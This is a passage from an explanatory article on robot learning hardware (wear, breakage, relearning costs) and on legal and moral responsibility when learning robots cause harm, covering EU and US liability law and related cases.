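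A leg broke during one of the main trials. Somebody replaced it within 10 minutes, and the experiment continued. (The paper attributes the break to one algorithm in one place and to the other elsewhere.) A screw was missing from the leg, which may have put too much load on the rest. An assembly mistake, rather than the policy, may therefore have caused the break, in which case it would be wrong to count it as damage from learning.

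Heat was another limit. A cheaper version of the robot, the Lite, uses plastic-geared motors. The torque a knee has to supply when two legs carry the robot is

$$\tau_{\text{knee}} = \frac{mg}{2}\,L\sin\theta$$

where $L$ is the length of the lower leg and $\theta$ its angle from the vertical. At 45 degrees, this comes to 0.54 newton-metres for the Lite, whose motors have a continuous rating of 0.28. The heat in a motor grows roughly with the square of the torque, so holding this posture produces almost four times the heat that the motor can get rid of. In a test with the joints stalled under a heavy load, one of the Lite's knees reached 72°C after about half an hour and shut itself down. The standard version needs 0.66 newton-metres from motors rated at 0.82, and kept running.

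### Wear and repair change the learning problem

Robot learning relies on the same action in the same state continuing to have the same range of effects. Wear changes those effects gradually, and repair changes them suddenly. The Open Ant's feet lost their shape as it practised. Its walking also wore fine dust off the wooden floor, which changed the friction under its feet. The robot was therefore changing the task as it learned, in a way that Lupu and colleagues say designers can hardly foresee or simulate.

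A robot that keeps learning can adapt to such changes, but only if the learner gives enough weight to recent data. The stronger of the Open Ant's algorithms can store a million steps, or about 33 hours of experience. An 80-minute trial fills 4 per cent of that, so the learner discards nothing, and steps from before a change still influence the policy afterwards. Physical Atari's learner takes a quarter of each training batch from the newest steps. Javed and colleagues adopted this method because earlier research had found it effective, but it should also help a learner adapt as the robot's body changes.

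Replacing a part can also make a policy perform worse, even if the new part is better. Javed and colleagues trained policies for six hours on one robot and then ran them on a second robot of identical design, with its own joystick. The policies did worse on all six games. In Pong, the second robot moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. Performance improved in the two games where the team continued training on the second robot. The test swapped whole robots, and replacing a single servo might matter less, but it is the nearest thing to a measurement of relearning after a repair.

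Ahn and colleagues report that policies trained on one D'Claw also worked on a copy that another laboratory had built 60 miles away. This is compatible with the Pong result, because Pong requires more precise timing than turning a knob with three fingers.

Relearning adds operating time, during which the robot may break again. If it needs $T$ hours to learn without interruptions, breaks every $\tau$ hours on average and needs $t_r$ hours to relearn after each repair, the total is

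$$T_{\text{total}} = \frac{T}{1 - t_r/\tau}$$

ROBEL ran for 483 hours between broken motors, so two hours of relearning after each repair would add less than half a per cent to its training time. If a robot breaks every ten hours, the same relearning makes a 20-hour task take 25 hours. If relearning takes as long as the robot usually lasts, the robot never finishes the task. Leo lasted five minutes on average when it learned from scratch, so just five minutes of relearning per repair would have kept it from finishing.

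Engineers can also mistake a software problem for wear. In some Open Ant runs, performance suddenly dropped to almost nothing and later recovered, for reasons the team doesn't understand. The same thing happened in simulation, where parts don't wear out. A technician who replaced a motor during one of these drops would probably have credited the recovery to the new part.

### Sturdy or repairable?

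A designer can try to prevent breakages or make them cheap to repair. Physical Atari shows the value of sturdy parts, since plastic gears wore out and metal ones lasted for weeks. The Open Ant combines both approaches. Its standard version has oversized motors with metal gears, joints that can't move the legs into each other, and printed parts that are easy to replace. The standard version costs about $2,200, compared with $500 for the Lite, not counting the printing. The Lite still learned to walk in all five of its trials, so a laboratory that needs only hour-long runs could buy four Lites for the price of one standard Ant.

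The choice depends on how long each breakdown lasts. A cheap robot might break every 50 hours and need a €5 part and ten minutes' work. A sturdy one might run for 1,000 hours but then need a €1,500 part and two hours' work, and stand idle for 120 hours waiting for the part. If both also need half an hour of relearning, then at the earlier wage and €10 an hour for robot time, breakdowns cost about 40 cents per hour of running for the cheap robot and about €2.80 for the sturdy one. Most of the difference comes from the expensive part and the wait for it. A laboratory that kept a spare on the shelf would pay about €1.60 per hour for the sturdy robot, plus the money tied up in the spare.

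A cheap robot loses its advantage if someone has to stand by for frequent repairs, or if a breakage ruins a long experiment. The advantage also doesn't extend to large machines. Lupu and colleagues solved the problem of random exploration by using larger motors than necessary, but expect that more complex robots could need much more effort. Meng and colleagues built SafeFall because one bad fall can damage a full-sized humanoid's sensors and motors beyond repair.

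Making a robot sturdier can also shift damage from the robot to the people and objects around it. The Open Ant's metal-geared motors can produce up to 4.1 newton-metres, almost three times as much as the Lite's 1.4. The extra torque hardly matters to anyone near a 1.2 kg robot, but on a larger one, motors that withstand the robot's mistakes can also push harder against anything in the way, including the person supervising it.

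## Who is responsible for harm during learning

Suppose a warehouse company is training a robot arm to pack boxes. An experimenter on its staff chose the reward and the area in which the arm may move. The company bought the arm from a robot maker, which had installed a software supplier's learning program on it. A supervisor stands nearby with an emergency stop button. On the third day, a visitor walks past as the arm tries a movement it has never made before. It swings out over the walkway at 1.5 metres per second. The supervisor notices the swing when the arm is 25 centimetres from the visitor, about a sixth of a second before impact. The arm breaks the visitor's wrist, then hits a steel post and breaks its own elbow joint.

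The question of who is responsible for this can mean four different things:

- *Who caused it?* The arm's movement caused the injury. In a weaker sense, so did everyone whose choices led up to it, including the visitor who took that route.
- *Who is to blame?* A person is blameworthy if they did something wrong without a good excuse, such as ignoring a danger they knew about.
- *Who had a duty to prevent it?* This duty exists before any accident, and also if no accident ever happens.
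- *Who has to pay?* This person or company owes the visitor compensation, or bears the cost of the arm.

The questions of who caused an injury, who had a duty to prevent it, who is to blame and who pays can have different answers. The visitor helped to cause the accident but did nothing wrong. The supervisor had a duty to stop the arm, but isn't to blame if nobody could have pressed the button in time. An insurer may pay without having caused anything. The arm caused the injury, but it has no duties and can't pay compensation.

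Blame depends on what each party controlled and what it did with that control:

| Party | What it controlled | What would make it blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | the reward, the permitted area, when the arm explores | letting the arm reach over a walkway without checking who uses it |
| Employer | the building, the fence, the budget, who may enter | sending visitors past an unfenced arm |
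| Robot maker | the arm's strength, brakes and built-in limits | selling an arm whose speed limit doesn't work |
| Software supplier | the exploration rule and its default settings | defaults that allow fast random movements near people |
| Supervisor | the stop button | ignoring a visitor who was plainly walking into danger |

### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. His argument has five steps:

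1. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has control. The maker's manual describes how the machine behaves, and the operator decides on that basis how to use it. The operator answers for harm if the machine works as described, and the maker answers if it doesn't.
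3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so its maker can't predict what it will do. If it uses reinforcement learning, the maker can't remove its errors either, because it learns by making them.
4. Often the operator has no control either, because the machine is too fast or knows more than the operator does, or because constant supervision would cost too much.
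5. So there is a growing class of machine actions that nobody controls well enough to be responsible for.

Matthias adds that society can't do without such machines. One of his examples is a robot pet that learns to gallop because this uses less battery power, and then runs into a small child. The maker never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

The warehouse accident fits the argument well. Nobody commanded the arm to swing. The maker and the software supplier had never seen the warehouse, the experimenter couldn't foresee what the arm would try on the third day, and the supervisor had a sixth of a second to react.

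### Control over the risk

The main reply is that people can control a risk without being able to predict the event. A quarry owner who blasts rock can't predict where each stone will land but can close the road first. Similarly, the experimenter knew that an exploring arm moves unpredictably, since that is the purpose of exploration. Even without predicting the swing, they could have made the permitted area smaller, slowed the arm down or trained it at night.

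Matthias comes close to this reply. He writes that the creator of a reinforcement learning system can't eliminate its errors and "must explicitly permit them". But permitting errors is a choice that a person can make carefully or carelessly. In a footnote, he also accepts that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". His critics consider it the main point, because it identifies a person who made a decision about the risk.

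He also has an answer to the claim that risks are predictable. It may be a fact that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, he says, but that doesn't guarantee that a given lift will make no errors, so it is no help in deciding who is responsible. This seems too strict. Suppose that the arm makes 5,000 movements a day for 20 days, that one movement in 10,000 takes it over the walkway, and that somebody is within reach 1 per cent of the time. The expected number of people hit is

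$$5{,}000 \times 20 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.01 = 0.1$$

or roughly a 10 per cent chance of an injury. A fence that stops 99 out of 100 such swings lowers this to about 0.1 per cent. The experimenter can't know which movement will be the dangerous one, but can still calculate that the fence makes the training about 100 times safer. Most people would blame someone who knew these figures and left the fence out.

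The third step of the argument also overstates how much control the maker loses. The limits around the policy can stay fixed while learning changes the policy itself. If the maker or the experimenter had capped the arm's speed at 0.25 metres per second, the supervisor would have had a full second to react, whatever the arm had learned.

This reply covers only dangers that somebody had reason to expect. If the arm had hurt the visitor in a way that nobody could have imagined, or if everyone had taken sensible precautions and the visitor had been very unlucky, there might be nobody to blame. That isn't obviously a problem, since harm without a culprit is not new. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a sandstorm through no fault of their own. He says that nobody is responsible for such accidents and that society shares the cost. He worries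 that learning machines will make such cases common. Whether they do depends largely on how careful people are about the limits.

The reply is harder to apply when control is divided. The experimenter may have thought that the walkway was closed, while the employer thought that the arm couldn't reach it. The maker may have expected a fence, and the supplier may have expected the maker to cap the speed. Each assumption was reasonable, but together they left the visitor unprotected. This also happens with machines that don't learn, but it is more likely during learning because the arm's behaviour keeps changing, and a true assumption can become false within days. The practical remedy is to assign responsibility in advance, for example by naming one person who knows what the others are relying on and must approve every change to the arm's limits.

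Finally, the law can make a company pay the visitor's hospital bill without showing that anyone was to blame. Under *strict liability*, a company can be liable for harm that it didn't foresee and wasn't careless about. Matthias's conclusion seems to leave the visitor without compensation because he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

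Even a perfectly attentive supervisor in the warehouse could not have stopped the arm in time. It needed only about 167 milliseconds to reach the visitor, which is roughly a human reaction time, and it would also have needed time to brake. The supervisor is still an obvious candidate for responsibility, because they were present and didn't press the button they held, but it would be fairer to ask whether they could have acted earlier. That depends on whether they saw the visitor coming, and whether they were allowed to stop the training for that reason or their manager would have complained about the lost time.

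A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. A self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its poor oversight of its operators. This was not a pure case of a moral crumple zone, because the operator could have been watching the road, but the only person convicted had the least say over how Uber ran its tests.

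*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a 2026 opinion article in Social Europe, similarly argues that in factories and warehouses, accountability for new risks must rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology, not with the workers who use it.

### Product liability in the European Union

Matthias assumes that a maker who can't predict a machine has lost control of it. EU law instead bases control on whether the manufacturer can change the robot, which is a much easier test to meet than being able to predict it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer still has control of a product after selling it if it can supply software updates, itself or through another company. It also has control over any component or modification it has agreed to.

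Liability under the directive is strict. The visitor has to prove an injury, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. A court judging this has to consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm.

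The robot maker in the warehouse case might raise four defences:

- *The arm was safe when we sold it.* This normally protects a manufacturer, but not if the defect lies in software within its control. The introductory notes expressly mention machine-learning algorithms.
- *Nobody could have known.* A manufacturer escapes liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This would be hard to argue here, since roboticists have known for decades that exploration produces dangerous movements. Member states may also abolish this defence for particular kinds of product.
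- *We warned the buyer.* A warning alone doesn't make an unsafe product safe. The maker could still argue that it sold the arm for use behind a fence, because a court also has to consider the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use.
- *The supervisor should have stopped it.* A mistake by a third party doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the visitor. A mistake by the visitor might, for example if they had climbed over a barrier.

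The last rule gives the supervisor some protection, because the maker gains nothing against the visitor by blaming them.

The visitor probably couldn't explain what went wrong inside a neural network. But if the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, which could include the training records. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the arm was defective. It also presumes this if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the visitor shows that one is likely. The defendant may then try to prove that the arm wasn't defective.

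Who counts as the manufacturer depends on where the learning software came from. The table applies the rules to variations of the case, assuming the defect is in the software. The entries on trials and prototypes are less certain than the others because the directive has no specific rule for testing.

| Where the learning software came from | Who is liable to the visitor |
|---|---|
| The maker sold the arm with the supplier's software on it | the maker and the supplier; the visitor can claim the full sum from either |
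| The employer installed the supplier's software without the maker's agreement | the supplier, and possibly the employer if this substantially modified the arm |
| The experimenter wrote it and installed it without the maker's agreement | possibly the employer, if this substantially modified the arm |
| The employer built the whole robot for its own warehouse | the employer, if the trial counts as the first use in a commercial activity |
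| A university is testing its own prototype, outside any commercial activity | probably nobody under this directive; the visitor has to prove fault under national law |

Many researchers use free, open-source learning software. The directive doesn't cover such software if its developers supplied it outside a commercial activity. But a maker that builds the software into an arm and sells the arm is liable for the software's defects.

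A *substantial modification* is a change big enough for the law to treat the result as a new product. According to the directive's introductory notes, an AI system's continuous learning can cause one. Product safety rules define the threshold, and for machines the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery* (2023) counts only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk so much that the machine needs certain new protective measures. Ordinary learning therefore would not usually qualify if the manufacturer sold the arm as a learning robot. Turning a fixed-program arm into a learning one could qualify, and the experimenter's employer might then be liable as the manufacturer.

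The outcome can depend on when the robot was sold. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If the employer bought its arm in 2024, the old directive of 1985 still applies, and it has no special rule that stops the maker from arguing that the arm learned the behaviour after the sale. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification after 9 December 2026 may bring an older product under the new rules.

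Where the accident happens also matters, because each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and a person generally can't sue a private company under the directive alone. According to Jones Day, only Hungary had passed its law by June 2026, and ten other countries had published drafts. The law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published even a draft by early December, although its government expected to meet the 9 December deadline.

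A visitor who can't use product liability needs to show that somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so national law still governs them. In the warehouse case, the visitor would probably do best to sue the employer, which decided not to put up a fence and in most countries is also liable for the negligence of its staff.

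### Machinery rules

Safety rules for machines can affect who pays compensation, even though they don't award it. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.

The Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. It contains rules on *self-evolving behaviour*, its term for behaviour that a machine develops through machine learning, though its list of definitions doesn't include the phrase. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves in this way. A learned safety filter that stops the arm when a person approaches could fall under this rule, but the packing policy would not, because its job isn't to protect anyone.

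The regulation's safety requirements also apply to the machine as a whole. The risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise from behaviour the manufacturer expects the machine to learn. The control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space. An arm that swings out over a walkway may well break this rule, depending on how the manufacturer defined that space. If it does, the visitor's compensation claim becomes easier to prove.

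The European Parliament and Council exempted machines specially designed and built for research, for temporary use in laboratories. This exemption would cover many of the prototypes in robot-learning experiments, but not the warehouse arm, which is a commercial product outside a laboratory. A company that builds a robot and puts it into service for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has to meet the same requirements as one that sells robots.

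### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A university that trains a robot arm in its own laboratory is therefore outside the Act. The warehouse company can't rely on the testing exemption if its training counts as a real-world test.

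As adopted in 2024, the Act sets conditions for real-world tests of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The company running the test must have a plan approved by the authorities, normally obtain participants' informed consent, and be able to supervise the test effectively. It remains liable for any damage under ordinary liability law. The testing conditions don't cover a robot arm that packs boxes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making such tests possible for more industrial products.

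That proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026. Machinery was one of the most disputed subjects in the negotiations. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, explains that the Parliament wanted to exempt machinery and several other regulated products, arguing that a second set of rules would only duplicate the first.

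Accounts differ on whether the AI Act's high-risk rules still apply directly to machinery. McGinley (2026), in *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, reports that the final text excludes machinery. Social Europe also reports that machinery is no longer directly subject to the high-risk rules, and that the Commission has until August 2028 to add similar safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists machinery among the products that must comply with the AI Act from 2 August 2028. The exclusion seems more likely, because two of the accounts describe it specifically, while the third mentions machinery only in a list of examples. Either way, the Act's high-risk rules placed no duties on the maker of the warehouse arm in December 2026.

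### Employers' duties and ISO 10218

The EU's 1989 Framework Directive on safety at work requires employers to protect their workers in every aspect of their work. They must avoid risks where they can, assess those that remain and deal with them at the source. They must also prefer measures that protect everyone to measures that protect one person at a time. A fence meets this standard much better than a supervisor with a button. Workers have safety duties too, but these don't reduce the employer's responsibility, so the supervisor has another legal protection against becoming a moral crumple zone.

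The employer owes these duties to workers, so a visitor has to rely on national rules about the safety of other people on the premises. An authority may fine the employer for breaching either the duties or the rules, and the visitor can use the breach as evidence that the employer was careless.

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has two parts, one for companies that make robots and one for those that install them in a workplace. An employer that sets up its own training cell takes on the installer's tasks, which include assessing the risks of the whole workspace. The new edition also includes guidance on contact between robots and people, such as limits on force and pressure, that was previously in a separate document. It covers the safety of the whole application, since an arm that is harmless when it holds nothing may be dangerous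 when it holds a knife.

The standard has long limited an arm to 0.25 metres per second while a person controls it manually from inside the fence. The warehouse arm was moving six times as fast, but this limit didn't apply because the arm was running by itself. The employer would still have to show that it had other protection for people on the walkway, such as a fence or a scanner that stops the arm when someone comes near.

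ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. A court may use them to judge what a careful company would have done, but they don't determine who pays. A company that followed the standard may still face a claim, especially if its risk assessment assumed movements that the arm no longer makes.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

In the United States, the visitor could sue the employer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in a case from 1947. A person is negligent if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

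$$B < P L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm and $L$ its size. In the earlier example, the fence lowers the expected number of injuries from 0.1 to 0.001. If an injury costs $50,000, the fence reduces the expected loss by about $4,950. Leaving it out to save $2,000 would be negligent. Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly, but it shows how someone can be legally at fault even if nobody predicted the swing.

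The visitor could also bring a product liability claim against the maker and the software supplier. Such liability is often strict, though the rules differ between states. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, an article by a product liability lawyer, describes three kinds of claim. The visitor can argue that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that this particular arm had a manufacturing fault, or that the maker failed to warn about a danger.

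According to the article, it is unclear what counts as a robot's "design" if its neural network keeps changing after the sale. One possible answer is that the visitor can challenge the parts that stayed the same, such as the exploration rule and the lack of a speed limit, without having to challenge the policy the arm had on the day of the accident. Like the reply to Matthias, this would place any fault in the decision to allow certain risks.

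American courts have traditionally applied strict liability to products but negligence to services. Some companies now install a robot at a customer's site and keep monitoring and updating it for a fee. The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) reports that courts are increasingly willing to apply product liability to software and AI systems in such arrangements. If the employer built the arm itself and never sold it, a negligence claim would probably be the visitor's main option, because strict liability mostly applies to companies that sell products.

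A jury can also divide the fault. The Legal 500 mentions a $329 million verdict in Miami in August 2025, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The jury put a third of the fault on Tesla and the rest on the driver, but Tesla also had to pay $200 million in punitive damages. In the warehouse case, a jury could divide the fault among the employer, the maker and the supplier.

If the arm had hit the supervisor instead, the employer's workers' compensation insurance would normally pay. It requires no proof of fault, but it usually prevents workers from suing their own employer. The supervisor could still sue the maker.

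### Who pays for the arm

The employer will probably have to pay for the broken elbow joint, unless insurance or a contract covers it. In the EU, a company can't claim for its own losses under the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only natural persons. The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for professional purposes, so the employer couldn't claim for the steel post either.

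The visitor's belongings are treated differently. A watch, a private phone or a laptop used both at work and at home is covered, but a laptop used only for work is not.

The result is similar in most of the United States. Under the *economic loss rule*, a buyer generally can't use negligence or product liability to recover the cost of a product that damaged only itself. The visitor's injury doesn't change this, because it is a separate loss. The employer has to rely on its contract with the maker.

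A warranty might cover the joint if it was weaker than the maker had promised. The maker would probably refuse to pay if the contract excluded wear from experimental use or the experimenter had changed the limits. The employer might then seek payment from the software supplier, whose contract may also have exclusions. Before training begins, the employer should therefore check whether the warranty covers exploration and who pays if the learning program breaks a part while staying within the maker's limits.

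This division affects the employer's incentives. The employer pays for worn gears and broken joints, so it has a reason to prevent damage to the arm. But the maker or an insurer may bear some of the cost of injuries, which gives the employer less reason to spend money preventing them. Safety duties and negligence claims partly correct this by making the employer responsible for careless training as well.

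### Lawsuits and injuries so far

Apart from the Uber crash, which involved a car under test, a limited search of news reports found no documented injury or lawsuit involving a robot in training or testing. Two lawsuits come fairly close, but the claims in both are allegations.

A 73-year-old parking attendant is suing the delivery company Starship Technologies, according to Gazeta.Ru's *Женщина подала в суд после того, как ее сбил робот-доставщик* (2026), which cites the New York Post. She alleges that one of the company's robots suddenly turned round at Arizona State University, knocked her down and then started moving towards her again as she lay on the ground. Police noted a cut of about 10 centimetres on her arm, and her representatives say she also fractured her spine. The robot was making deliveries, and nothing in the report indicates that it was learning or being tested.

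The other lawsuit concerns Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, says it dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. The company denies his claims and says it dismissed him for poor performance. Thubron reports no injuries to people.

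The lack of other cases is only weak evidence that learning robots rarely hurt people. A laboratory has little reason to publicise a bruised hand, and an injured employee who receives workers' compensation may never go to court.
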